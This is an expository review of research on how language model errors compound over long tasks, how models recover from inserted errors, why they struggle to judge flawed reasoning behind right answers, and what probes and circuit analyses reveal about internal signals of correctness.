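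With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is still 37%. Recovery helps only when the result depends on where the model finishes, not on whether it made an error along the way. This is often true of a mathematics problem, where correcting a line only takes extra time, but not of a task in which an agent has already sent the email or deleted the file. If one error in twenty can't be repaired, a model with the same 1% error rate has roughly a 60% chance of avoiding such an error for 1,000 steps, and that chance falls exponentially with the length of the task. LeCun's formula then applies again, but with an error rate of 0.05% instead of 1%.

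### Errors at a few places

Li and colleagues examined where errors occur when a problem gets longer but requires the same skill. They tested four small open models on seven tasks, including multiplication of long numbers. Another task was a written-out parity problem, in which the model follows 10 to 50 actions and the answer depends on whether a count is odd or even. The researchers sorted the mistakes in each task into a few types, such as recalling the wrong item or updating the count incorrectly.

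Accuracy fell as the chains grew longer, and one or two types of mistake caused most of the errors. In the parity problem with 50 actions, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling the wrong name. Other types of mistake changed only mildly with length. The risk of error is therefore mostly concentrated in the few places where the model has to retrieve the right item from earlier in the text.

This does not refute exponential decline. A 2,000-token answer with 50 risky places and a 1% risk at each would have a 61% chance of containing no such errors. If every token carried that risk, the chance would be almost zero. But longer problems have more risky places, so the decline remains, only slower. The risk at each place may also grow, since a model choosing among 50 names has more ways to pick a wrong one than a model choosing among ten. The growing share of wrong-name errors doesn't show whether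 this happens, because more risky places alone would make these errors more common.

When errors are concentrated in a few places, a repair can target them. The network was more uncertain where it made the key mistakes. Li and colleagues traced these mistakes to competition between attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads supported the right continuation while others strengthened a wrong one, and switching off a single head could often restore the right token. The researchers built a system that detects uncertainty and chooses a head to switch off. It raised the average accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, by 6.8 percentage points over the seven tasks. When the researchers gave the system the exact locations of the errors, average accuracy rose from 41.7% to 61.3%, which suggests that a good part of the difficulty in these tasks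 was knowing when to intervene.

### Recovery from inserted errors

Researchers can measure recovery directly by putting an error into a model's reasoning and letting the model continue. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models this way. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, and a separate model then altered this text, for example by moving a decimal point, replacing a multiplication with a division, or turning "60% of $5" into "60% more than $5". The original model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it, with no warning and no instruction to check.

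The researchers compared the results with ordinary attempts at the same problems. GSM8K consists of school word problems and MATH-500 of harder competition problems.

| Model | GSM8K, ordinary | GSM8K, error inserted | MATH-500, ordinary | MATH-500, error inserted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 45.4% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
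| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

The inserted error hardly affected DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, still answered more than two fifths of the school problems correctly. Sometimes it flagged the mistake with a remark such as "Wait a minute", and sometimes it continued with the right number without comment. Nemo, a smaller model, nearly always failed. The assumption that models never recover is therefore false, though it is nearly true of some models.

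These are the chances of recovering before the end of the answer, so they are higher than the recovery rate per step. If ten steps remained after the inserted error, the recovery rate per step on the school problems would be roughly 23% for R1, 6% for Llama and 1% for Nemo. With an error rate of 1%, these rates would keep the three models on track for about 96%, 85% and 53% of a long task. The exact figures depend heavily on the assumed number of steps, but the differences between the models are too large to result from that assumption alone.

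Although the competition problems are harder than the school problems, all seven models kept a larger share of their ordinary accuracy on them. Solutions to the competition problems are usually longer, which may give a model more chances to notice an error. QwQ did much worse when another model had written the beginning of the solution, scoring 24.0% on the school problems instead of 66.4%. Silver and colleagues suspect that QwQ's self-checking depends on a familiar writing style, which the other model's text lacked.

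Inserted errors may be easier to catch than a model's own. A model is unlikely to have written "60% more than $5" itself when the problem says "60% of $5", and the sudden mismatch may expose the error. When a model makes its own mistake, it has often given the wrong token a fairly high probability, and the same misunderstanding may still affect the next few lines. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest inserting wrong continuations to which the model gives a high probability. The errors they inserted were also mostly local slips, and a model that can correct a wrong multiplication may not detect that it has chosen the wrong method. Models therefore probably recover from their own errors less often than these results imply, at least the models of early 2025 that the study covered.

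### Earlier errors and later accuracy

An error may also make the next one more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning and almost no knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn of the conversation, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models could do a single turn almost perfectly.

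Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment when answering without a chain of thought, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. This corresponds to an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn. At a constant error rate of 1%, it would not have reached that point until turn 69. Larger models went more turns without a mistake than smaller ones, although the task did not require the extra knowledge that a larger model can hold. Voting over several answers improved results only marginally.

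Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right, so the decline was not just old mistakes carried forward. Models might do worse because the text grows longer or because it contains their earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that had a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100.

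Both explanations were right for the smaller models. Even with an error-free history, their accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start. Models with more than 200 billion parameters did almost perfectly with an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to pretraining, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is more likely to continue with another wrong sum. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains good examples.

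Self-conditioning matters only when the model can recover from a mistake. If one mistake ruins the answer, later mistakes make no difference, so the compounding-error formula still holds. When recovery is possible, self-conditioning makes it less likely and may raise the error rate even after a correction, because the wrong line is still in the text. If the error rate rose from 1% to 3% while the recovery rate stayed at 20%, the share of steps on track would drop from 95% to 87%.

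The result seems to conflict with the recoveries that Silver and colleagues observed, but the two experiments differ in how much of the text was wrong. Silver and colleagues put one error into otherwise sensible working, where it might stand out as a slip. In the running-total task, dozens of errors could make up a large part of the history and set a pattern, and the model had no room to reason before it answered.

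Reasoning models did well in both experiments. The accuracy of Qwen3 models in thinking mode stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to favour correct results over likely continuations, or that the models may have benefited because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the conversation before each new turn. The models' written reasoning did not refer back to their previous answers, so they presumably recalculated the total from scratch. Deleting the earlier history also reduced the problem for ordinary models. Neither asking them to check their answers nor prompting them to write a chain of thought fully solved it.

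A system can therefore limit the damage from past errors by keeping them out of the model's context. This works for a running total because the model can recompute it from the words it has received. It is harder to do in a long programming project, since a fresh start would also discard decisions the model still needs. Sinha and colleagues report self-conditioning in more realistic agent tasks as well, including simulated household chores and online shopping.

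They also measured how many additions a model could carry out in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even very large models could do no more than six. With one, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If GPT-5 never recovered from an error, its result would imply an error rate of about one in 10,000 additions. These are models from 2025, and adding up a list is an unusually uniform task. Still, a model that generates one token at a time can evidently be right over thousands of steps, which rules out the strongest form of the compounding-error argument.

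### When more steps make an answer worse

More steps do not always bring more opportunities to recover. Jin, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, describe reasoning as a series of adjustments to a provisional answer. Each adjustment can bring the answer closer to the truth or move it further away. For an answer that is a single number, their model is

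$$d_k=(1-\gamma\alpha)\,d_{k-1}-\gamma\varepsilon$$

Here $d_k$ is the distance from the right answer after step $k$, $\gamma$ is how strongly the model reacts to what it has just worked out, $\alpha$ is how well the step addresses the problem, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, then apart from the noise, a perfectly chosen step ($\alpha=1$) halves the distance and a thoroughly misleading one ($\alpha=-1$) increases it by half. An irrelevant step ($\alpha=0$) only adds noise.

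Jin and colleagues derive from this that the expected error first falls and then rises, so a chain of thought has a best length. The error turns upward only if later steps are worse than earlier ones, for example because the model has nothing useful left to check and starts to generate irrelevant ideas. If steps are equally good, equally noisy and equally influential throughout, the expected squared error moves in one direction towards a fixed level, as the share of steps on track did in the recovery model.

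Their experiments suggest that this can happen. Models saw a few rounds of chess, poker, dice or blackjack with some unusual rules they had not been told about, and had to work out the rules. On one unusual chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while the corresponding reasoning models stayed below 25%. The DeepSeek comparison is not entirely fair, because the reasoning model was a 32-billion-parameter version and DeepSeek-V3 has about 670 billion parameters. But OpenAI's o3, a full-sized reasoning model, also did worse than GPT-4o.

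In one poker game, a hand of only prime numbers beat three of a kind. After more than two and a half minutes of reasoning, o3 concluded that hands with fewer duplicates win. This incorrect rule would also explain why five different primes beat three of a kind, and o3 did not discover the error in its own reasoning. When the researchers told o3 how to break the problem down and limited its output to 1,000 tokens, it found the rule about primes after 59 seconds of reasoning.

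## Producing a solution and evaluating one

o3's incorrect poker rule fitted the hands it was based on, so checking it against those hands would not have exposed the error. To reject the rule, o3 would have had to compare it with other rules that fitted equally well and check whether the evidence favoured it.

Producing an answer, judging an answer and judging the reasoning behind it are three separate tasks. Suppose a student calculates 17 × 24 by writing 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 78 and 340 + 78 = 408. The final answer is right only because the mistake in the addition cancels the mistake in the second multiplication. A model that calculates 408 itself and compares it with the student's answer has produced an answer and recognised a correct one, but it has not judged whether the student's reasoning supports that answer.

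The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model produces correct answers and how well it recognises them. A model can be better at either. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) compare how well models solve problems with how well they judge the reasoning in given solutions, and call the difference the production-evaluation gap.

### Problems that are easier to check than to solve

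For some problems, checking a solution is clearly easier than finding one. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms that they are 83 and 97. In some optimisation problems, a solver can attach a dual certificate, a second set of numbers that proves no better solution exists. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it.

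Such solutions contain everything needed to check them, but many answers don't. The number 408 doesn't include the steps that produced it, so the obvious way to check it is to multiply again. Adding up distances shows that a delivery route is shorter than 50 km, but showing that it is the shortest possible route usually means ruling out the alternatives. One bad step is enough to reject a written argument, but accepting it requires being right about every step, including any the writer left out.

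### Recognising facts

Facts are also easier to recognise than to produce. A model asked for the capital of France has to produce a name, while a model asked whether the capital is Paris only has to choose between yes and no. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied when this gap appears by teaching models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each of 150 facts and trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, only on these sentences. As training went on, they asked each model to name the cure, to confirm the right cure and to reject a wrong one.

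Every model learned to tell the right cure from a wrong one while it could still hardly ever name it. Further training closed this gap in most models, but it persisted throughout in the smallest version of Phi-4. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to name the cures collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level.

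Davidson and colleagues found the same stages in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked the models about S&P 500 closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When little had been written about an event, the models could neither state the number nor recognise it. With more coverage they could recognise it, and with more still they could also state it. The models never fully reached the last stage for lottery numbers from any year.

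Recognition failed in a different way when a fact changed. The researchers rewrote the training sentences with a new answer and trained the models again. The models then gave only the new answer, but when asked to check answers, they accepted the old one as well, because no sentence had stated that it was now wrong. A model could therefore name the current office-holder correctly and still approve a document that named the previous one.

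Results of this kind depend on which wrong answers the researchers choose. Davidson and colleagues point out that "banana" is much easier to reject than "London" as the capital of France. A model's own wrong answers tend to be harder to reject, because it has given them a fairly high probability.

A verification score also needs a baseline. If 10% of the answers to be checked are wrong, a model that accepts everything is right 90% of the time. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score that a model would get by always giving the more common verdict. If $\alpha$ is the share of wrong answers, $a$ the chance that the model accepts a right one and $b$ the chance that it rejects a wrong one, the usefulness of its verdicts is

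$$U=(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,b-\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)$$

If one answer in ten is wrong, a checker that accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones judges 91.5% of answers correctly. This is only 1.5 percentage points better than accepting everything. As the source of the answers becomes more accurate, a checker has to be more accurate to do better than accepting everything.

### Errors of strong and weak models

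More accurate models also make errors that are harder to find. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models attempted 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. Each model then judged solutions from all 15, writing a chain of thought that ended in a verdict of correct or incorrect. The researchers scored each verdict by whether the solution's final answer was right, so the experiment measured how well models recognise correct answers, whatever the quality of the reasoning.

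The stronger the model that wrote the solutions, the smaller the share of its wrong answers that verifiers rejected. Problem difficulty probably doesn't explain this. Although strong models fail mainly on hard problems, Zhou and colleagues found no clear relation between a problem's difficulty and the share of wrong answers that verifiers rejected. A likelier explanation is that a strong model's wrong answer comes with fluent and mostly correct working, while a weak model's working is more often visibly confused.

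Verifiers accepted correct answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones. A verifier that solves the problem itself will reject a correct answer whenever its own answer differs, and its own answer is wrong more often on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues therefore examined the reasoning of verifiers that had rejected correct answers, looking for mistakes in their solutions.

A verifier can improve a weak model's results more than a strong one's. Suppose a weak model is right half the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 82% are right. Now suppose a stronger model is right 80% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of its right answers but half of its wrong ones. Then 88% of the accepted answers are right, so the verifier has cut the gap between the two models from 30 percentage points to six. These numbers are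 invented, but when GPT-4o checked solutions from the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, the gap between them shrank by 75.7%.

Using a stronger verifier did not always help. On problems of medium difficulty, a model's ability to verify rose roughly in proportion to its ability to solve. On very easy or very hard problems the relation was weaker, and GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful than a model with 7 billion parameters. Most of the 15 models did not reason at length before giving a verdict, and Zhou and colleagues report that longer reasoning helped. Even so, as a model improves and makes fewer errors, a verifier of equal ability will probably miss a larger share of those that remain, which is a problem for self-checking.

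### Right answers with flawed reasoning

A verifier that compares answers can do well in such experiments without evaluating any reasoning. Sun and colleagues removed this shortcut by testing models on 1,001 solutions that had the right final answer but flawed reasoning. They started from sound solutions to school and competition mathematics problems and introduced one of four flaws:

| Flaw | How the researchers made it | Solutions |
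| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing premise | They removed a fact from the question, so that nobody could solve it, but left the solution as it was | 258 |
| Shuffled steps | They put the steps in random order | 259 |
| Missing step | They deleted an essential step | 228 |
| Circular reasoning | They had Gemini 3 Flash write a wordy solution that merely asserts the answer | 256 |

The researchers checked all the solutions by hand. Nine reasoning models graded each one from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 for a flawed solution counted as correct. The models also solved 861 of the original problems and graded two sets of control solutions to them, one with correct reasoning and answers and one with both wrong. The researchers then recruited 195 American adults to do the same four tasks on a smaller set of problems.

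| Task | Nine models | 195 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solve the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Accept a sound solution | 90.5% or more | 83.1% |
| Reject flawed reasoning with a wrong answer | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
| Reject flawed reasoning with a right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

OpenAI's o1 had the lowest score on the last task and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 the highest. GPT 5 scored 51.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 79%. The models caught most of the circular solutions, but many models struggled with shuffled steps and all did poorly with missing steps. They did worse on the competition problems than on the school problems. They wrote more tokens to grade a flawed solution with a right answer than to solve a problem, whereas people graded solutions faster than they solved problems.

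The models rejected nearly every solution with a wrong answer. Gemini 3 Flash had written these solutions, so the models might have recognised them by their style. Sun and colleagues had it write 240 more wrong solutions in the style of the original solutions, and the five models they tested still rejected 89% to 99.6% of them. A model that can reliably solve a problem is therefore very good at rejecting someone else's wrong answer to it.

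But checking matters most on problems that a model can't solve reliably. The model's own answer is then a poor standard to check against, so it would have to find the faulty step by evaluating the reasoning. Sun and colleagues found models weak at this, even on easy problems.

Training a model to judge individual steps did not remove the weakness. Sun and colleagues also tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution. One with 7 billion parameters rejected 93.8% of the solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of the flawed solutions with right answers. It caught about half of the missing steps.

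### Evidence of answer confirmation

Sun and colleagues attribute the failures to answer confirmation bias. The models can easily work out the right answer, and seeing it in a solution makes them more likely to accept the reasoning that leads to it. The researchers first looked for evidence in what the models wrote while grading. They used Claude Haiku 5.5 to label each chain of thought according to whether the grader had solved the problem itself or followed the student's steps, and whether it had missed the flaw, explained it away or penalised it.

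Graders often solved the problem themselves. They frequently missed flaws or explained them away when the answer was right, but mostly did not when it was wrong. In one problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bicycle trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. The student's solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then states that he rode 25 miles between the stops. DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the solution never mentioned the 15 miles, but inferred that the student must have used them "internally" and gave full marks.

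Not every example is so clear. GPT 6 Astra gave full marks to a solution that used an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to assert that a group of 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, contains 20 trucks. Sun and colleagues object that Astra credited the student with an equation the student never wrote. But the solution did mention that 20 and its double add up to 60, which is enough to show that 20 is right, so Astra's verdict is easier to defend than the jargon makes it seem.

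The labels are also rough. On a sample of 100, they matched the researchers' own labels 73% of the time for the way of working and 75% for the handling of the flaw. Random labels in the same proportions would have matched about half the time for the way of working, since there were only two options. The instructions to Claude Haiku also defined solving the problem independently as solving it and then glossing over the student's steps, which builds part of the conclusion into the label. For closed models, the researchers had only summaries of the chains of thought.

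The researchers therefore examined four open models with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations to test what information those activations contain. They recorded the activations at the last token of the student's solution, just before the model began its evaluation. They then trained a probe to distinguish sound solutions that the model accepted from flawed ones that it rejected. For GPT-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, the probe correctly classified about 89% of new examples of these two kinds, but fewer than half of the flawed solutions that the model had accepted.

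Sun and colleagues infer that the right answer had corrupted the network's representation of the reasoning. But the model's verdict was correct in all the probe's training examples, so the probe may have learned to predict the verdict rather than whether the solution was sound. That alone would make it fail on flawed solutions the model had accepted. The researchers therefore trained another probe with such solutions included, and for GPT-oss-20B it still did little better than chance on them.

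This average conceals a large difference between the kinds of flaw. The researchers also report how often a probe trained on all the groups detected each flaw, next to how often GPT-oss-20B's own verdicts did:

| Flaw | Detected by the verdict | Detected by the probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 97.3% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 66.4% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 84.0% |
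| Missing step | 41.1% | 56.9% |

When steps were shuffled, the activations contained much information that the verdict did not reflect. The same was true of two other models, including Qwen3-235B, whose verdicts caught half of the shuffled solutions while the probe caught 92.5%. When premises were missing, the probe did about as well as the verdicts, so the model may not have detected the flaw. A single bias is unlikely to explain both results. A probe can also pick up signs of disorder, such as a solution that ends on an intermediate line, even if the model does not treat them as a fault. The next section covers other evidence that a model has internal signals that are not reflected in its answers.

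Probes show only what information is present, so Sun and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the answer affects the verdict. This method replaces some of a network's activations during one run with activations from another. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and made a copy of each with the answer raised by one. They ran the model on the copy, saved its activations at the answer, and inserted them into a run on the original. The verdict changed from correct to incorrect in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. Changing the answer in the text had about the same effect.

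The final answer clearly influences the verdict, but the altered answer was wrong, which is a good reason to reject a solution even without noticing the flaw. In one case, GPT-oss-20B rejected a solution after the patch because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and its reasoning included no objection to the empty jargon that made up the explanation. In another case, it called the altered answer correct and accepted the solution. The experiment shows that a right answer helps a flawed solution pass, but not that the model would otherwise have found the flaw. A better test would remove the final answer from the solution, or use problems whose answers the model can't work out.

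### How far the comparison with people goes

Sun and colleagues found a gap of 6.3 percentage points between solving and evaluating for people, much smaller than the models' gap. One reason is that people solved fewer problems. Claude Fable 5 has a gap of at least 11 points, although it did better than people at both tasks. People also graded only school problems, while the models' scores include competition problems, on which the models did worse.

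People were also stricter. They rejected about 17% of the sound solutions, while no model rejected more than 9.5%, and a stricter grader catches more flaws even without understanding them any better. A fairer measure averages the share of sound solutions that were accepted and the share of flawed solutions with right answers that were rejected. People score 79% on this measure, GPT 5 scores between 71% and 74%, and Claude Fable 5 scores at least 87%. The older models still do worse than people, and o1 does much worse, but the best recent models do at least as well.

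People performed close to chance at spotting missing steps. The grading instructions mentioned logical leaps, but none of the six worked examples lost marks for a missing step, and many teachers would accept a solution that skips an easy subtraction. This part of the test may measure a convention about how much to write down, so poor scores on it are weak evidence that models can't evaluate reasoning.

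Shuffled steps are better evidence because one of the worked examples was a shuffled solution graded 1. GPT-5.4 graded a solution that used the total of 22 hours before calculating it. It called the order "not ideal" but found no real flaw and gave full marks, against the instructions.

Sun and colleagues suspect that the models evaluate reasoning poorly because developers reward them for final answers, but they did not test the effect of training. They tested the models only on mathematics.

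### Errors in research papers

Tests on research papers show much faster progress. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, needed an automatic checker because their project at the University of Zurich had used AI to generate 1,000 economics papers on the effects of public policies, too many for experts to review. They drew up a codebook of research errors called CRED and measured what share of these errors different systems detected. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, detected around 30%. By February 2026 the best models detected five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol detected 99%. The lowest price for detecting half of the errors fell about ninetyfold in a year.

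These percentages measure recall, the share of known errors that a system finds. The 99% applies to test cases with a single error, and recall fell when a paper contained more than one. The researchers probably planted the errors, because it would be hard to know exactly how many naturally occurring errors a paper contains. The benchmark covers only the types of error in its codebook.

Recall has to be read together with precision, the share of reported errors that are real, since a system that flags every sentence will find every error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott assessed precision with an expert's help, but only for Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they chose it, so there is no precision figure for the model that reached 99% recall. They also found that the systems' confidence scores were too unreliable for deciding which papers a person could safely leave unread.

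Models have done similarly well on medical papers. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, describes a test of 15 language models on clinical-trial papers in which researchers had inserted errors. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, and the weakest model found more than half. In a 2008 study using such papers, human reviewers found 27%, but nobody had asked them to list every error, and many may have stopped at the first serious one.

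Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) compared two verifiers on mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected errors in them. Both missed roughly 40% of these errors, even with the findings of eight runs combined. Both also reported several problems per paper that matched no known error, though some of these may be real mistakes that nobody has corrected yet. Older models did far worse. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Son and colleagues in which no model detected more than 21.1% of the errors serious enough for a published correction, or had a precision above 6.1%. At that precision, about fifteen of every sixteen reported errors are false alarms.

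The results on policy papers and on flawed mathematics solutions can both be correct. Both show models improving, since o1 caught a quarter of the flawed solutions and Claude Fable 5 more than four fifths. Sun and colleagues did not test Codex 5.6 Sol, so their data do not contradict its score. The errors also differ in kind. If a paper's text gives an effect of 15 percentage points and its table gives 12, a checker can find the error by comparing the two. In the flawed solutions, the student's answer matches the model's own, so the most obvious comparison suggests that nothing is wrong.

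Neither set of results gives a good estimate of how many of its own errors a model would find. Gemini 3 Flash or the researchers had deliberately introduced the flaws in the mathematics solutions, and the errors in the CRED test cases were probably deliberate too. By contrast, an error that remains in a finished paper is one that its author, and often a referee, has already missed. Similarly, a strong model has usually avoided or fixed the obvious errors while writing, so those left in its answers tend to be harder to find.

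## Signals of error inside the network

When GPT-oss-20B graded solutions with shuffled steps, a probe could often detect the disorder in the model's activations even though its verdict did not reflect it. A model needs more than information about an error to correct it. For example, a model that has just written 17 × 4 = 78 could have information about the mistake in its activations and still leave it uncorrected.

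| What happens | Example | How researchers test for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information about the error is present | The activations differ from those after a correct product | Train a probe on the activations |
| The model uses it | Later layers compute a lower chance that the line is right | Change the activations and see whether the output changes |
| The model reports it | It writes that 78 is wrong | Ask the model |
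| The model acts on it | It continues with 68 | Look at the rest of the answer |

A model can act on an error or report it without doing both. Llama 3.3 70B continued with the right number and made no comment, while DeepSeek-R1 pointed out the missing 15 miles in the bicycle problem but still gave full marks.

As with the shuffled solutions, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, because the rest of the network may not respond to the pattern the probe has found. The probe may also have detected something that merely accompanies errors, such as the difficulty of the question.

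Circuit analysis uses activation patching to find the parts of a network that affect a particular output. Suppose one component's activations are copied from a text with an error into the model's run on a matching correct text. If the verdict moves towards "invalid", that component contributes to detecting the error. This is evidence that the model uses the component's information about the error, at least for that kind of text. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together reproduce most of the model's behaviour on the task.

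### Arithmetic checks that run too early

Bertolazzi and colleagues used circuit analysis to find out how four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, detect errors in addition. In a typical problem, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The solution contains the equation 5 + 8 = 13 and the conclusion that Jane has 13 apples. The text ends with "The above reasoning is", and the model has to supply the next word, such as "valid" or "invalid".

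The researchers put a wrong number in the equation, the conclusion or both. They gave a model credit only if it rejected the wrong solution and accepted the matching correct one, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Error in the equation only | Same error in both places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
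| Phi-3 Mini | 89.5% | 41.0% |

The models usually detected the error when the equation gave 16 and the conclusion gave 13. They usually accepted the solution when both gave 16, even though all four models predicted the right sum every time they had to complete the equation themselves.

The circuits explain much of this difference. They contain attention heads that compare the digits of the two numbers, which Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads. A typical consistency head attends strongly from a digit in the conclusion to the corresponding digit in the equation when the two match, so it responds to 16 and 16 just as it does to 13 and 13. To test whether the models rely on these heads, the researchers took the heads' attention patterns from a text with an error only in the equation and inserted them into a run on a text with the error in both places. Changing six heads was enough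 to make Qwen 2.5 1.5B detect many more of the repeated errors. However, the researchers also multiplied the patterns by about three, which made the heads' influence stronger than normal.

The models compare the numbers in their middle layers, but in three of the four models, a probe could read the correct sum from the activations only in later layers, too late for the comparison. In Phi-3 Mini, the probe had some success in the middle layers, and this model was also the best at detecting repeated errors. This is what one would expect if timing is the problem, though one model is little evidence.

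Bertolazzi and colleagues then made the sum available to earlier layers. Every number in these problems lies between 10 and 19, so only the second digit can be wrong. After Qwen processes the first digit, its later layers contain a prediction of the second. The researchers took the activations from layer 22 at the first digit and added them to layer 1 at the second digit, which probably gave the early layers access to the correct digit. They report an improvement of about 81% on repeated errors, presumably in percentage points, since they describe the gap as effectively closed. Accuracy on errors in the equation alone did not fall markedly. Two of the other models also improved greatly, but Llama improved only modestly.

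This shows that a model can detect the error if it has the right sum early enough, but lateness may not be the only reason it normally fails. Training may also have favoured comparing numbers because this is an easy way to catch most errors. If so, the model might not use the right sum even if it were available in time.

The study covers only single-digit addition, but it suggests why the error in 17 × 24 could be hard to detect. The faulty working uses 78 and 418 consistently, so a consistency head would detect no mismatch. The head would be more likely to respond if the model had miscopied 78 as 68 in the last line, even though that slip would have made the final answer correct.

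A chain of thought may do naturally what the researchers did by hand. If the model writes "17 × 4 =" again and produces 68, the output of its last layers becomes a token and enters the first layer on the next pass. The model can then compare 68 with the earlier 78. This would help explain why reasoning models recover from errors better than models that must give a verdict immediately, though it only works if the model redoes the step.

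### Reading correctness from activations

Other studies look for a signal of whether an answer is right, without tracing how the network computes that signal. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) tested probes at different places in a model's response. The signal was strong immediately after the prompt, before the model had written anything. It weakened as the response went on, then peaked at the tokens containing the answer itself, such as the name of a city in a longer sentence.

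The early signal can't come from checking an answer, because there is no answer yet. The study interprets it as information about whether the model can generally answer the question. A probe that uses only this signal could predict errors fairly well, but it would give the same score to a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The later peak is more promising. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) proposes that the signal comes from both information that flows from the question and information in the answer alone. It tests this in 12 models by blocking the flow from the question's key words and measuring how much the probe's predictions change.

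Reasoning models are better for studying checking because they often produce several provisional answers before the final one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split chains of thought into passages at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check". Another model extracted the provisional answer from each passage and compared it with the true answer. The researchers then trained a probe to predict, from the activations at the end of a passage, whether its answer was right.

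Each probe's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The probes scored above 0.7 on mathematics and logic problems from the sources they were trained on, apart from a few weaker results in logic, and one scored above 0.9 on AIME problems. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe could also predict, before a provisional answer appeared, whether it would be right. These predictions were correct about 65% of the time after the first tenth of a passage and 79% at the end.

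The probes transferred well between similar kinds of mathematics but less well elsewhere. One trained on school word problems scored 0.82 on new problems of the same kind and 0.80 on competition problems, but only 0.56 on logic puzzles. A probe that detected a single, general signal of error should work on any subject, so the poor transfer suggests that the probes partly rely on cues specific to a subject, or that the network represents correctness differently in each.

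Zhang and colleagues also used a probe to stop the model once the probe rated an answer likely enough to be right. This saved up to 24% of the tokens without lowering accuracy, and they conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use that information. Earlier work they review is consistent with this, since methods that read a model's activations tended to estimate its confidence better than methods that asked the model.

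The saved tokens are evidence that models continue after reaching a right answer, which is a different failure from missing a wrong one. The probe also learned to interpret the activations from up to a thousand problems with known answers, feedback that a model doesn't get while solving a problem. The signal was much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model, than in a reasoning model built from it. Training on long chains of thought may therefore strengthen the signal as well as the habit of checking.

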